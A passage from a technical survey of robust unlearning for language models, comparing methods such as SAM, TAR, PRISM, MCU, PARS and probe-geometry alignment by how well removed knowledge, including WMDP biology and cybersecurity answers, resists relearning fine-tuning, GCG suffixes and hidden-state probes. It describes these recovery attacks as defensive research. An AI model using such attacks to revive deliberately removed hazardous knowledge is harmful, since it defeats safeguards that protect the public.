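A larger radius causes other problems. On the Harry Potter books, Fan and colleagues found that $\rho=0.001$ did not reduce word-for-word relearning. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced it from 58.4 to 53.0, but slightly increased the recovery of knowledge and lowered the retain-set score from 35.5 to 23.9. They describe the largest radius as preventing effective forgetting, but in their results forgetting was complete before the attack and the damage was to the retain set.

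The assumption about the attacker's direction is also doubtful. NPO gives almost no weight to an answer that has become very unlikely, so reversing the NPO loss simulates an attacker who concentrates on knowledge that is still partly visible and ignores the answers that the model seems to have forgotten best. A real attacker minimizes ordinary training loss, whose gradient is typically largest for those forgotten answers. Attackers who fine-tune on unrelated text don't follow the reversed forget loss at all, though SAM also beat plain NPO when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on news reports, math problems and film reviews.

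Xiao and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran a much longer attack. They made the model unlearn a whole forget set, fine-tuned it on 80% of that set for 100 epochs, and tested it on the facts in the other 20%. Those facts share as little information as possible with the attacker's texts, so a high score means that the attack revived knowledge instead of teaching it. The resistance that SAM had shown to 20 examples almost disappeared under this attack. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.1% with NPO and 57.7% with NPO and SAM, compared with 57.6% for the original model. On the biology questions, adding SAM to NPO lowered the score from 66.7% to 61.9%, still close to the original 64.0%. With RMU, SAM changed the score by about one point on each subject.

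### Simulating several steps of fine-tuning

An obvious response is to simulate more of the attack. Tamper attack resistance (TAR), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced, copies the model during training and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. Starting from $\theta^{(0)}=\theta$, a simple version of the simulated attack is

$$\theta^{(j+1)}=\theta^{(j)}-\alpha\,\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{attack}}\big(\theta^{(j)}\big),\qquad j=0,\dots,K-1$$

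The trainer then measures how harmful the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less successful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) writes this objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}\big(\mathrm{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is a collection of attacks and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the loss after the attack. In practice, a retain loss has to accompany it.

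SAM is close to the special case in which the attack has one step, always has length $\rho$, and reverses the forget loss. TAR drops all three restrictions. Its simulated attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved path, and it can use an ordinary training loss and a realistic learning rate. The attacker's loss can also differ from the loss the trainer uses to judge the result.

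TAR's training is harder because it must account for how a change to the starting weights would affect the outcome of the attack. By the chain rule, the exact gradient passes backward through every attack step and is multiplied each time by $I-\alpha H$, where $\alpha$ is the attacker's learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at that step. First-order versions ignore $H$ and apply the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights. This saves memory, but the approximation gets worse as the simulated attack gets longer.

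The original TAR experiments used 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology models and 24 on the chemistry and cybersecurity models, with 500 steps by default. TAR resisted many of them, but its protection was inconsistent against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. Its protection depends on the collection $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$, much as JPU's depended on its collection of prompts. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, the TAR model resisted tampering but lost nearly all of its writing ability. TAR does not train against adversarial prompts.

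### Perturbing attention heads to resist fine-tuning

Other researchers have tried to resist fine-tuning without simulating it. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, AAAI 2026) presents ALMPU, a method that perturbs the outputs of selected attention heads, which are the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. ALMPU is closer to LAT than to SAM, although Tian and Zhou designed it to resist attacks on the weights.

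ALMPU first looks for the attention heads that matter most for predicting the hazardous text in the forget set. With the weights frozen, it learns a scaling factor for each component of each head's output to help the model predict that text. A penalty keeps most factors near zero, and ALMPU selects the heads with the largest factors. It then alternates between an RMU update to the weights and an attack step, which adds to each selected head a vector chosen to make the model's predictions on the forget set match the original model's.

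The published algorithm computes the RMU update without those added vectors. If the experiments followed it exactly, the attack would have no influence on the weights, and training should produce an ordinary RMU model. The results differ from RMU's, so the experiments presumably kept the vectors during the weight update or in the finished model, but the paper doesn't make clear which. If the finished model contains the vectors, somebody with the weights could remove them.

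On Zephyr-7B, RMU and ALMPU both started at about 30% in biology. Fine-tuning on ten forget-set examples raised RMU to 48.4% and ALMPU to 33.3%. With 50 examples, they reached 63.9% and 57.8%, compared with 64.6% for the original model. ALMPU, like SAM, delayed relearning. Tian and Zhou motivate ALMPU with a different attack, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, but it made no difference there because plain RMU already resisted the attack. With 500 such texts, RMU scored 31.5% and ALMPU 31.9%, while NPO had returned to 60.2%.

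Choosing the right heads seems to matter less than the paper suggests. When Tian and Zhou perturbed every head in the RMU layer, accuracy after 50 examples was 56.9%, slightly below the 57.8% for selected heads. Accuracy before the attack was higher with every head perturbed, at 36.1%, so selection mainly improved the initial forgetting. The paper reports no measure of general ability, so it is unclear whether the extra protection reduced it.

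### Smoothing hidden states as well as weights

Yan and colleagues combine the SAM step with a defense in the hidden states. They call the method PRISM, for probe-guided iterative smoothness minimization. They first train a probe to distinguish forget-set text from retain-set text using the original model's hidden states at one layer. To make the probe less sensitive to small shifts, they also train it on perturbed hidden states:

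$$z^{\mathrm{adv}}=z+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\mathcal{L}(z)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss. They then freeze the probe and train the language model so that the probe classifies forget-set text as harmless. The forget loss adds this goal to an NPO-style loss, and SAM perturbs the weights against the sum.

The last part of PRISM protects the retain set. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the forget and retain gradients, PRISM removes from $g_f$ everything that lies along $g_r$:

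$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\,g_r$$

The part of the forget step that remains leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The formula also removes the shared part when the two gradients agree and the forget step would have helped reduce the retain loss. A similar projection reduced model utility in AGT-AO, but PRISM does better with projection than without it.

Yan and colleagues motivate PRISM partly by a failure they observed in NPO with SAM. When they retrained a model on the Harry Potter books it had unlearned, its score on retain-set questions fell from 32.8 to 8.7 within 50 steps. They call this a catastrophic collapse and suggest that SAM leaves the weights in an unstable region. In the fuller results, the failure looks temporary. The table shows retain-set scores during relearning on all 400 of the attacker's examples and on a sample of 100.

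| Method | Before attack | 400 examples, 50 steps | 400 examples, 100 steps | 100 examples, 50 steps | 100 examples, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 30.3 | 25.0 | 57.4 | 6.0 | 59.6 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 8.7 | 60.7 | 18.4 | 61.7 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 63.2 | 38.9 | 61.8 |

By step 100, NPO with SAM had almost caught up with PRISM. With 100 examples, NPO without SAM dipped even lower. The dip therefore isn't specific to SAM, and an attacker can get past it by training a little longer. The model recovers because the retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia, so relearning the books helps it answer the retain set's questions.

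PRISM's protection is strongest for exact wording. After 100 relearning steps on 400 examples, word-for-word reproduction returned to 6.8 with PRISM, 15.6 with NPO and SAM, and 17.6 with NPO and a retain loss. Scores on questions about the books were almost the same, at 33.0, 35.4 and 33.8 respectively. Removing the SAM step from PRISM raised reproduction to 16.7 but barely changed the question score, which was 32.3. In this experiment, flattening the loss made passages harder to relearn but not the facts in them, which matter more when the target is hazardous knowledge.

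Yan and colleagues also trained RMU models to relearn the books, and the results confirm that latent adversarial training (LAT) does little to protect against changes to the weights. After 50 steps on 100 examples, the score for word-for-word reproduction reached 91.9 for plain RMU and 93.9 for RMU with LAT.

### Flatness on forget data and on retain data

Fan and colleagues flatten only the forget loss. According to *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025), this may be the wrong loss to flatten for some purposes. Tang and Khanna studied image classifiers trained by gradient ascent on the images to be forgotten and ordinary descent on the rest, with SAM applied to the combined loss.

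SAM normally helps a classifier learn the features that images of one class share, without memorizing the accidental details of each image. For a simplified two-layer network, Tang and Khanna proved that SAM keeps this advantage on the retain set but loses it on the forget set, where it fits accidental details about as much as standard training does. They also showed that SAM learns the useful features of retained data faster, so the trainer can put less weight on the retain loss and more on forgetting.

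Their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two image collections, showed a similar split. SAM gave the best overall balance because it preserved accuracy on retained and new images, but standard training was often better at forgetting, with lower accuracy on the images to be forgotten. Overfitting, usually a fault, helps with forgetting because a model that has fitted the quirks of particular images can misclassify them without changing how it classifies similar ones.

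Tang and Khanna used this observation to build a method called Sharp MinMax. It finds the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set and trains them toward a sharp minimum of the forgetting loss, and it uses SAM to train the other weights on the retain set. Their score combines accuracy on retained, forgotten and new images, relative to a retrained model. On ImageNet, gradient ascent averaged 83.8 out of 100 with standard training and 84.8 with a variant of SAM, while Sharp MinMax reached 87.9. Splitting the weights without any sharpness terms gave 80.2, so the split alone does not explain the improvement.

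For language models, this suggests that the kind of flatness should depend on the unlearning request. If someone wants one personal record deleted, the model should forget only those exact examples, and flattening the forget loss may extend the damage to similar ones. A flat forget loss is more useful to a developer removing dangerous virology, who wants the model to also forget facts worded differently from anything in the training text.

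Tang and Khanna report that relearning does limited harm after Sharp MinMax and mostly affects the separate group of weights. This is unexpected, because a sharp minimum should be easy to leave, which ought to make the method vulnerable. They also found that SAM made the other methods more resistant to relearning. Both results concern image classifiers, and nobody seems to have tested whether a language model's knowledge can be confined to a separate group of weights.

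### The directions that relearning restores first

SAM is meant to reduce curvature near the unlearned model. Xiao and colleagues instead asked which changes an attacker can most easily reverse by fine-tuning. They recorded activations from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which those activations vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variance, and many minor directions account for the rest.

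They then followed the activations through unlearning and relearning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let $v_k$ be the $k$th direction. The share of the change along $v_k$ that relearning reverses is

$$R_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

A value of 1 means relearning has returned the activation to its position before unlearning. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods moved the activations mainly along the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of this movement. It reversed much less of the movement along minor directions.

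To explain the pattern, the team treats fine-tuning as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's texts vary in the same directions as the forget set. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along $v_k$, recovery after $T$ steps is then

$$R_k\approx1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second, and it would need 50 times as many steps to reach 90%.

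Gradient descent in the two valleys follows the same law, so the weight approaches the bottom much faster in the steep one. In relearning, the valley is the attacker's loss, and its bottom is the original model. Relearning is therefore slower if unlearning pushed the model along a shallow direction than if it pushed the model up a steep side.

The formula implies that enough steps would restore everything. Xiao and colleagues add a reason to doubt this when the attacker has only some of the forgotten texts. Training on those texts also restores the features they share with the others, such as topic and style, which lie along dominant directions. Details particular to each text lie along minor directions, where gradients tend to cancel across a batch, and the attacker can learn little about one text's details from another.

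Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from an activation before computing the forget loss:

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

The direction $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the others are the directions of greatest variance around that average. In RMU, for example, the loss then pushes $P_\perp(h)$, instead of $h$, toward the random vector. The team removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

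MCU lowered RMU's accuracy on WMDP after relearning by only about one point in each subject. It worked better with MLP Breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP Breaking is a forget loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers to be at right angles to their original values. CIR removes dominant directions from each weight update rather than from the loss. The table gives accuracy before and after the long relearning attack. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of 20th-century events.

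| Method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the protection on WMDP, and MCU adds a few points. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for NPO and RMU. But when combined with CIR, SAM did better than MCU on the cybersecurity questions, possibly because CIR already keeps the updates away from the steepest directions, which leaves less curvature for SAM's tiny radius to handle. This is only a guess, since SAM slightly worsened the biology result. The paper's results for MLP Breaking with SAM but without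 CIR can't be used to check it, because the cybersecurity and Years rows are identical, probably through a copying error.

Small differences in this table mean little because the test sets are small. The team held out a fifth of its 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, or about 41 and 29. One question is therefore worth 2 to 3 points, as large as the gap between SAM and MCU in cybersecurity.

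Other comparisons support MCU more firmly. Among models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack, adding MCU to CIR lowered relearned accuracy from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology. Removing the dominant directions gave more protection than removing the same number of middle-ranked or random ones. MCU also reduced the rise in accuracy after relearning for Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. But the method is sensitive to details. Without the special treatment of the average activation, biology accuracy after relearning was 35.4%, higher than with CIR alone.

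Finally, the team designed an attack to undo MCU directly. The attacker has a copy of the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its activations match the original's on 80% of the forget set. Accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions rose from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% with MCU added. An attacker with the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one, so this is more a stress test than a realistic threat. The test is still demanding because the attacker knows exactly which activations to restore.

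## Training against a probe that reads hidden states

In both LAT and SAM, an attack perturbs the activations or weights and succeeds if it makes the model likely to output the forgotten answer again. A probe reads the answer from the hidden states, so it can succeed even when the answer never reaches the output. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that most unlearning leaves models exposed to such probes, and they propose training against them.

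### How information can stay hidden

In a model's last step, the output layer turns the final hidden state $R$ into one logit per token, $V = WR + b$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit does not change them. If moving $R$ along some direction $v$ adds the same number to every logit, the probabilities do not depend on where $R$ lies along $v$.

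For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state with two components, and $b = 0$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5\\ 1 & 5\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wv = \begin{pmatrix}5\\5\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the model stores a yes-or-no fact in the second component, as $+1$ or $-1$, and the first component is always 1. The logits are $(7, 6, 5)$ for yes and $(-3, -4, -5)$ for no. Both sets of logits give the three tokens probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Nobody can learn the fact from the output, but a probe that reads the second component gets it right every time.

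The theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues also covers directions that the output layer almost ignores. It measures how far $Wv$ is from adding the same constant $\lambda$ to every logit:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i - \lambda\big|$$

Let $S$ be the sensitive information, $C$ the text so far, and $Z$ the next token. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the random variation around that average. If this variation is normally distributed and the noise in the hidden state is independent of $S$ and $C$, then

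$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the entropy power $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads. Only the bound on the output contains $\varepsilon$. Training can therefore shrink $\varepsilon$ by changing $W$ alone, which removes the information from the output but leaves the hidden state unchanged.

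In the example, $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the last entry of $Wv$ were 5.2 instead of 5, the best constant would be 5.1 and $\varepsilon$ would be 0.1. With yes and no equally likely, the next token could then carry at most 0.01 nats of information about the fact, while the hidden state would carry 0.69 nats (one bit).

The theorem's assumptions fit real models poorly. The text so far determines a model's hidden state, so the state has no random variation independent of that text. Also, the entropy power is zero whenever $S$ has finitely many possible values, as in the example, and the lower bound then guarantees nothing. The example still works because it relies only on the arithmetic of softmax.

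Neither the theorem nor the example shows that unlearning creates such directions in practice. Llama-2-7B's output layer maps 4,096 components to 32,000 logits, and a typical matrix of that shape has no direction that shifts every logit equally. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* provides better evidence from trained networks. It reports that hidden features in many unlearned models still separate the forgotten classes but no longer align with the final classifier, and that a linear probe recovers nearly the original accuracy.

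In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found a similar gap between behavior and hidden states in a small language model that had memorized nine strings. They trained it to copy the predictions of another network that had never memorized the strings. The probability of reciting a string fell from 98% to 0.003%, but a probe could still distinguish the openings of memorized strings from control texts with 92% accuracy. The probe's best accuracy on the network being copied was 66%.

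### Probes that write answers

To look for hidden knowledge in larger models, Reisizadeh and colleagues train a separate probe at each layer. The probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and learns to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states $R^{(\ell)}$ of layer $\ell$:

$$\min_{W^{(\ell)}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid R^{(\ell)}(q,a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

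Here $q$ is a question and $a$ is its answer. Training uses 80% of the forget-set questions and updates only the probe. The probe then generates answers to the other 20%.

One MUSE question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. The NPO model outputs 2004, but a probe at layer 28 gives the correct year, 2005. On the MUSE news articles, several methods reduced word-for-word reproduction in the output to almost zero, but probes still recovered much of the text from several layers. On TOFU, nearly every method left more leakage in the model's hidden states than in its output.

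The most surprising result is that the team's probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the SimNPO or NPO models when the team rewrote WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions to require written answers. RMU seems to have forgotten the most on the multiple-choice version, where its accuracy is 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Li and colleagues had found almost nothing with linear probes.

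The new probes are linear, like the one used by Li and colleagues, and each is a single matrix applied to a hidden state. The earlier probe had to identify the correct letter from one hidden state, which is possible only if the model has already compared the four options by that point. RMU can disrupt this comparison without erasing the facts behind it. The new probes don't need the comparison because they generate an answer. They can use a different hidden state for each token, and every token they generate gives the model more context for the next. They also have far more capacity, with about 131 million weights for a model the size of Zephyr-7B, compared with about 16,000 for a four-way linear probe.

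The scoring may also account for some of the difference. An answer letter is either right or wrong, but another language model graded the written answers on a scale, using instructions the team adapted from their earlier paper, *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025). Those instructions give a middle grade to an answer that contains relevant knowledge but does not directly support the correct option, so some of RMU's apparent leakage could be general biology that the model was supposed to keep.

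### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

A probe with 131 million weights can easily memorize a few hundred answers. As with soft prompts, testing on held-out questions keeps this memorization from counting as leakage, but only if those questions share no facts with the training questions. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a random 80% sample includes about 16 per author. A probe could learn an author's name, home city or genre from those answers and reuse it on the remaining questions. The paper does not mention keeping each author's questions together. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but fail to state, filtered its training questions so that none shared facts with the test questions.

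Held-out questions also can't separate recall from lucky guessing. In the *Leak@k* experiments, a model retrained without the forgotten authors still gave the right answer in 16.9% of random samples. Probe scores on TOFU should therefore be compared with those from the same kind of probe trained on the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare them with the original model instead.

Researchers often use simple probes to reduce the risk that the probe solves the task itself, which is the reason *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives for choosing linear ones. But simple probes can miss a lot. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and a probe with an attention mechanism was right 88%. The attention probe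 scored only 28% after training on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that it was reading the answers and not computing them. This control is weak because random labels would also prevent a probe from learning to compute the answers.

A network that never learned the material is a better control. Rupa and Andy measured how accurately a probe recognized memorized passages in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and subtracted its accuracy at telling apart two sets of paraphrases the model had not memorized. The difference averaged 32 percentage points in the trained model and 19 in a version with random weights. More than half of the average difference therefore came from the texts and the network's architecture, although the trained model's advantage was larger in the deeper layers.

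Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a probe at all. They copy the unlearned model's hidden states at one layer into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure how much the answer's log probability falls. They do the same with a retrained model. If $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{unl}}$ and $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ret}}$ are the two drops at layer $\ell$, the unlearning depth score for a fact is

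$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ret}}\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{ret}}}$$

The sums include only layers where the retrained model's states cause a noticeable drop. A score of 0 means the original model can still use the unlearned states to give the answer, and a score of 1 means they are no more useful than the retrained model's. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen TOFU's forgotten authors from models that had not. At the settings that gave each method the best overall balance, RMU scored 0.67 and NPO 0.62, both below that threshold. This supports the finding that RMU leaves knowledge in the hidden states, at least on TOFU, and the evidence doesn't depend on a probe that might have learned the answers itself.

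### PARS

The training method by Reisizadeh and colleagues, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), gives the probe the attacker's role in a min-max objective. Let $L_p$ be the set of layers with probes, $\phi$ the probes' weights, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ the sum of the probes' losses when they predict the forget-set text. PARS solves

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_p(\theta,\phi),\qquad \min_\theta\;\ell_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\ell_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

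The probes learn to predict the text as well as they can, and the trainer then changes the model so that even the best probes predict it poorly. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is NPO, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is the ordinary training loss. The probes are at layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for TOFU, and at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of Llama-2-7B for the MUSE news articles.

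Refitting the probes is essential because the model could defeat a fixed probe by moving the information to a direction the probe ignores. PRISM, the method by Yan and colleagues, has this weakness because it freezes its probe before unlearning begins. A refitted probe can follow the information to its new direction. Refitting also limits how much the model can gain from the penalty, since a probe can always ignore the hidden states and predict each token by its overall frequency. The settings listed for PARS omit the number of probe steps between model updates, so the probes may lag behind the model.

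Like gradient ascent, the penalty applies to every token in the forget set, including common words, so the retain loss has to preserve the model's ability to handle ordinary language.

### PARS on TOFU and MUSE

The first table shows results on TOFU. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of answers that imply the correct answer, as judged by a separate language model. The 64-sample column gives the chance that at least one of 64 randomly sampled answers is correct. The GCG column measures how much of the answer's wording an adversarial suffix recovers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better except in the last column.

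| Method | Forget set | 64 samples | After relearning | After GCG | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 0.306 | 30.9 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 0.260 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 0.219 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 0.237 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 0.241 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 0.198 | 34.7 |

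PARS forgets the most before relearning and preserves the retain set well, but after relearning it scores exactly the same as NPO. The relearning attack restored 7.4 points to PARS and only 1.8 to NPO, so making the hidden states harder to read did not make the forgotten authors harder to relearn.

The next table gives the results for MUSE's news articles. "Verbatim" measures word-for-word reproduction and "knowledge" measures answers to questions about the articles. SURE is a version of NPO designed to survive quantization, and "SAM" means NPO with SAM.

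| Method | Verbatim | Verbatim, relearned | Knowledge | Knowledge, relearned | 64 samples | After GCG | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 | 0.175 | 55.2 |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 0.170 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 0.113 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 40.3 |
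| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 88.7 | 0.112 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 0.096 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 0.093 | 41.7 |

Here PARS resisted relearning better than SAM. Word-for-word reproduction rose from near zero with both methods, returning to 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM. Knowledge rose by 5.2 points with PARS and 7.8 with SAM. The attack also taught the models some of the text anew, since those unlearned with gradient difference and SimNPO ended up reproducing more of it than the original model did. The PARS model may therefore have learned these articles more slowly, whether or not it had kept less of them.

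These gains are smaller than those stated in the paper's text. According to the text, PARS reduced relearned reproduction by 61% and relearned knowledge by 19% relative to SAM, but the table's scores give reductions of 35% and 10%. For TOFU, the text reports perfect forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 samples, but the table shows a forget score of 13.0 and leakage only 13% below the original model's and 3% below NPO's.

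A PARS model asked the same TOFU question 64 times still has a 74% chance of answering correctly at least once. Much of this is guessing, because a model retrained without the authors it was meant to forget reached 56.5% on the same measure in *Leak@k*. If that rate is the target, PARS removed about 38% of the original model's excess leakage.

*Leak@k* also proposes RULE, a method that trains directly against repeated sampling. RULE samples answers from the current model and adds any that reveal the forgotten facts to the forget set. This reduced leakage over 64 samples to 2.9% on TOFU. That is far below the retrained model's score, so RULE probably teaches the model to avoid even correct guesses.

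PARS may have lowered scores too far on another measure, Min-K%++. This measure tests whether a text was in a model's training data by comparing the probability of the text's least likely tokens with what the model would typically assign. Lower scores suggest less memorization. PARS scored −104.6 on TOFU, while the original model and the other methods scored between −1.8 and −6.3. There is no reason to expect such a low score from a model that was never trained on text about TOFU's fictitious authors. An outsider could use the score to infer what the developer had tried to remove.

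### Probe-geometry alignment

Rupa and Andy take a narrower approach, targeting passages that a model has memorized word for word, such as the standard MIT software license. They train a linear probe to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases the model has not memorized, then test it on a passage left out of the probe's training. To succeed, the probe must find some general sign of memorization, since it can't rely on the wording of one text.

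Their method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), removes the difference that this probe reads. At each chosen layer $d$, let $\hat w_d$ be the probe's direction, and let $h_d(P_i)$ and $h_d(P_i')$ be the hidden states for memorized passage $i$ and its paraphrase. With $N$ pairs and a set $A$ of layers, PGA adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss on other text:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N|A|}\sum_{d\in A}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d\cdot\big[h_d(P_i)-h_d(P_i')\big]\Big)^2$$

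The trainer refits $\hat w_d$ every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. PARS penalizes whatever helps a probe predict the forgotten text, whereas PGA constrains one number per layer for each pair and leaves the rest of the hidden state unconstrained.

As a result, PGA does relatively little damage to the model's general ability. On Pythia-70M, it lowered the log probability of memorized passages by 3.25 nats per token, so each token became about 26 times less likely on average. The model kept 89% of its general ability, as measured by perplexity on other text. Training the model to answer "I don't know" lowered the log probability by only 1.05 nats and kept 79%. NPO lowered it by 19 nats but kept only 39%. When Rupa and Andy penalized the whole difference between the hidden states instead of one direction, they got at best 9 nats of forgetting for each nat of general ability lost, compared with 59 for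 PGA.

It is less clear whether PGA erases the signal of memorization. After training, a new probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out passage. Reversing the probe's answers would make all of them correct, so its accuracy of zero is not proof of erasure, though an auditor might take it as such. Rupa and Andy conclude that PGA reversed the signal without removing it, and they recommend reporting the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

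Alternatively, the test itself may produce the reversal. Suppose PGA makes the differences between seven memorized passages and their paraphrases sum to zero along some direction. If one passage has a difference of +6, the other six must average −1, so a probe trained on those six points the wrong way for the seventh. The same happens whichever passage is left out. Reversing the probe would then work on these seven passages but not on a new one. Testing on memorized passages that PGA had not trained on would distinguish the two explanations.

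The small number of passages also makes the scores noisy. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best score across five layers was at least 0.929 in about 5% of shuffles. High probe scores on this model are therefore weak evidence that a signal remains.

PGA's protection also depended on which hidden states the attacker probed. PGA had aligned only the hidden state of the last token, and a new probe that averaged the hidden states of all tokens scored between 0.914 and 0.955 in the middle layers. Training against averaged states lowered those scores to between 0.548 and 0.568, though the best nonlinear probe still reached 0.789 and the score at the last layer returned to 0.929. On Mistral-7B, probes at the five aligned layers fell from nearly perfect accuracy to between 0.500 and 0.714, while a probe at a layer that PGA had not aligned still scored 0.881.

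Rupa and Andy tested edits other than PGA on a small transformer that had memorized a secret, and in every case direct training on the secret brought it back within three steps. They did not test whether PGA resists relearning.

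## What adversarial training costs in compute and capability

Training against a simulated attacker takes more compute than plain unlearning, and it can damage abilities the developer wanted to keep. The extra compute is fairly easy to estimate, but the damage is harder to measure because the usual benchmarks miss much of it.

### Counting passes

A training pass runs text forward through the model to compute a loss, then backward to compute a gradient. Plain unlearning needs two passes per update, one on forget-set text and one on retain-set text. An attacker who perturbs the activations in $K$ steps adds about $K$ more, since each step needs a new gradient. With batches of equal size, training therefore costs

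$$\frac{2+K}{2} = 1+\frac{K}{2}$$

times as much. The six-step attacker in Latent Adversarial Unlearning roughly quadruples the number of passes.

SAM needs less compute because Fan and colleagues replace the attacker's search with a formula. SAM adds one forget gradient per update, which makes three passes instead of two. Simulated fine-tuning, as in TAR, adds a full training pass for each simulated step and needs a second copy of the weights. With trained probes, one forward pass can supply the hidden states for several probe updates, so the extra compute depends mostly on how large the probes are and how often the trainer refits them.

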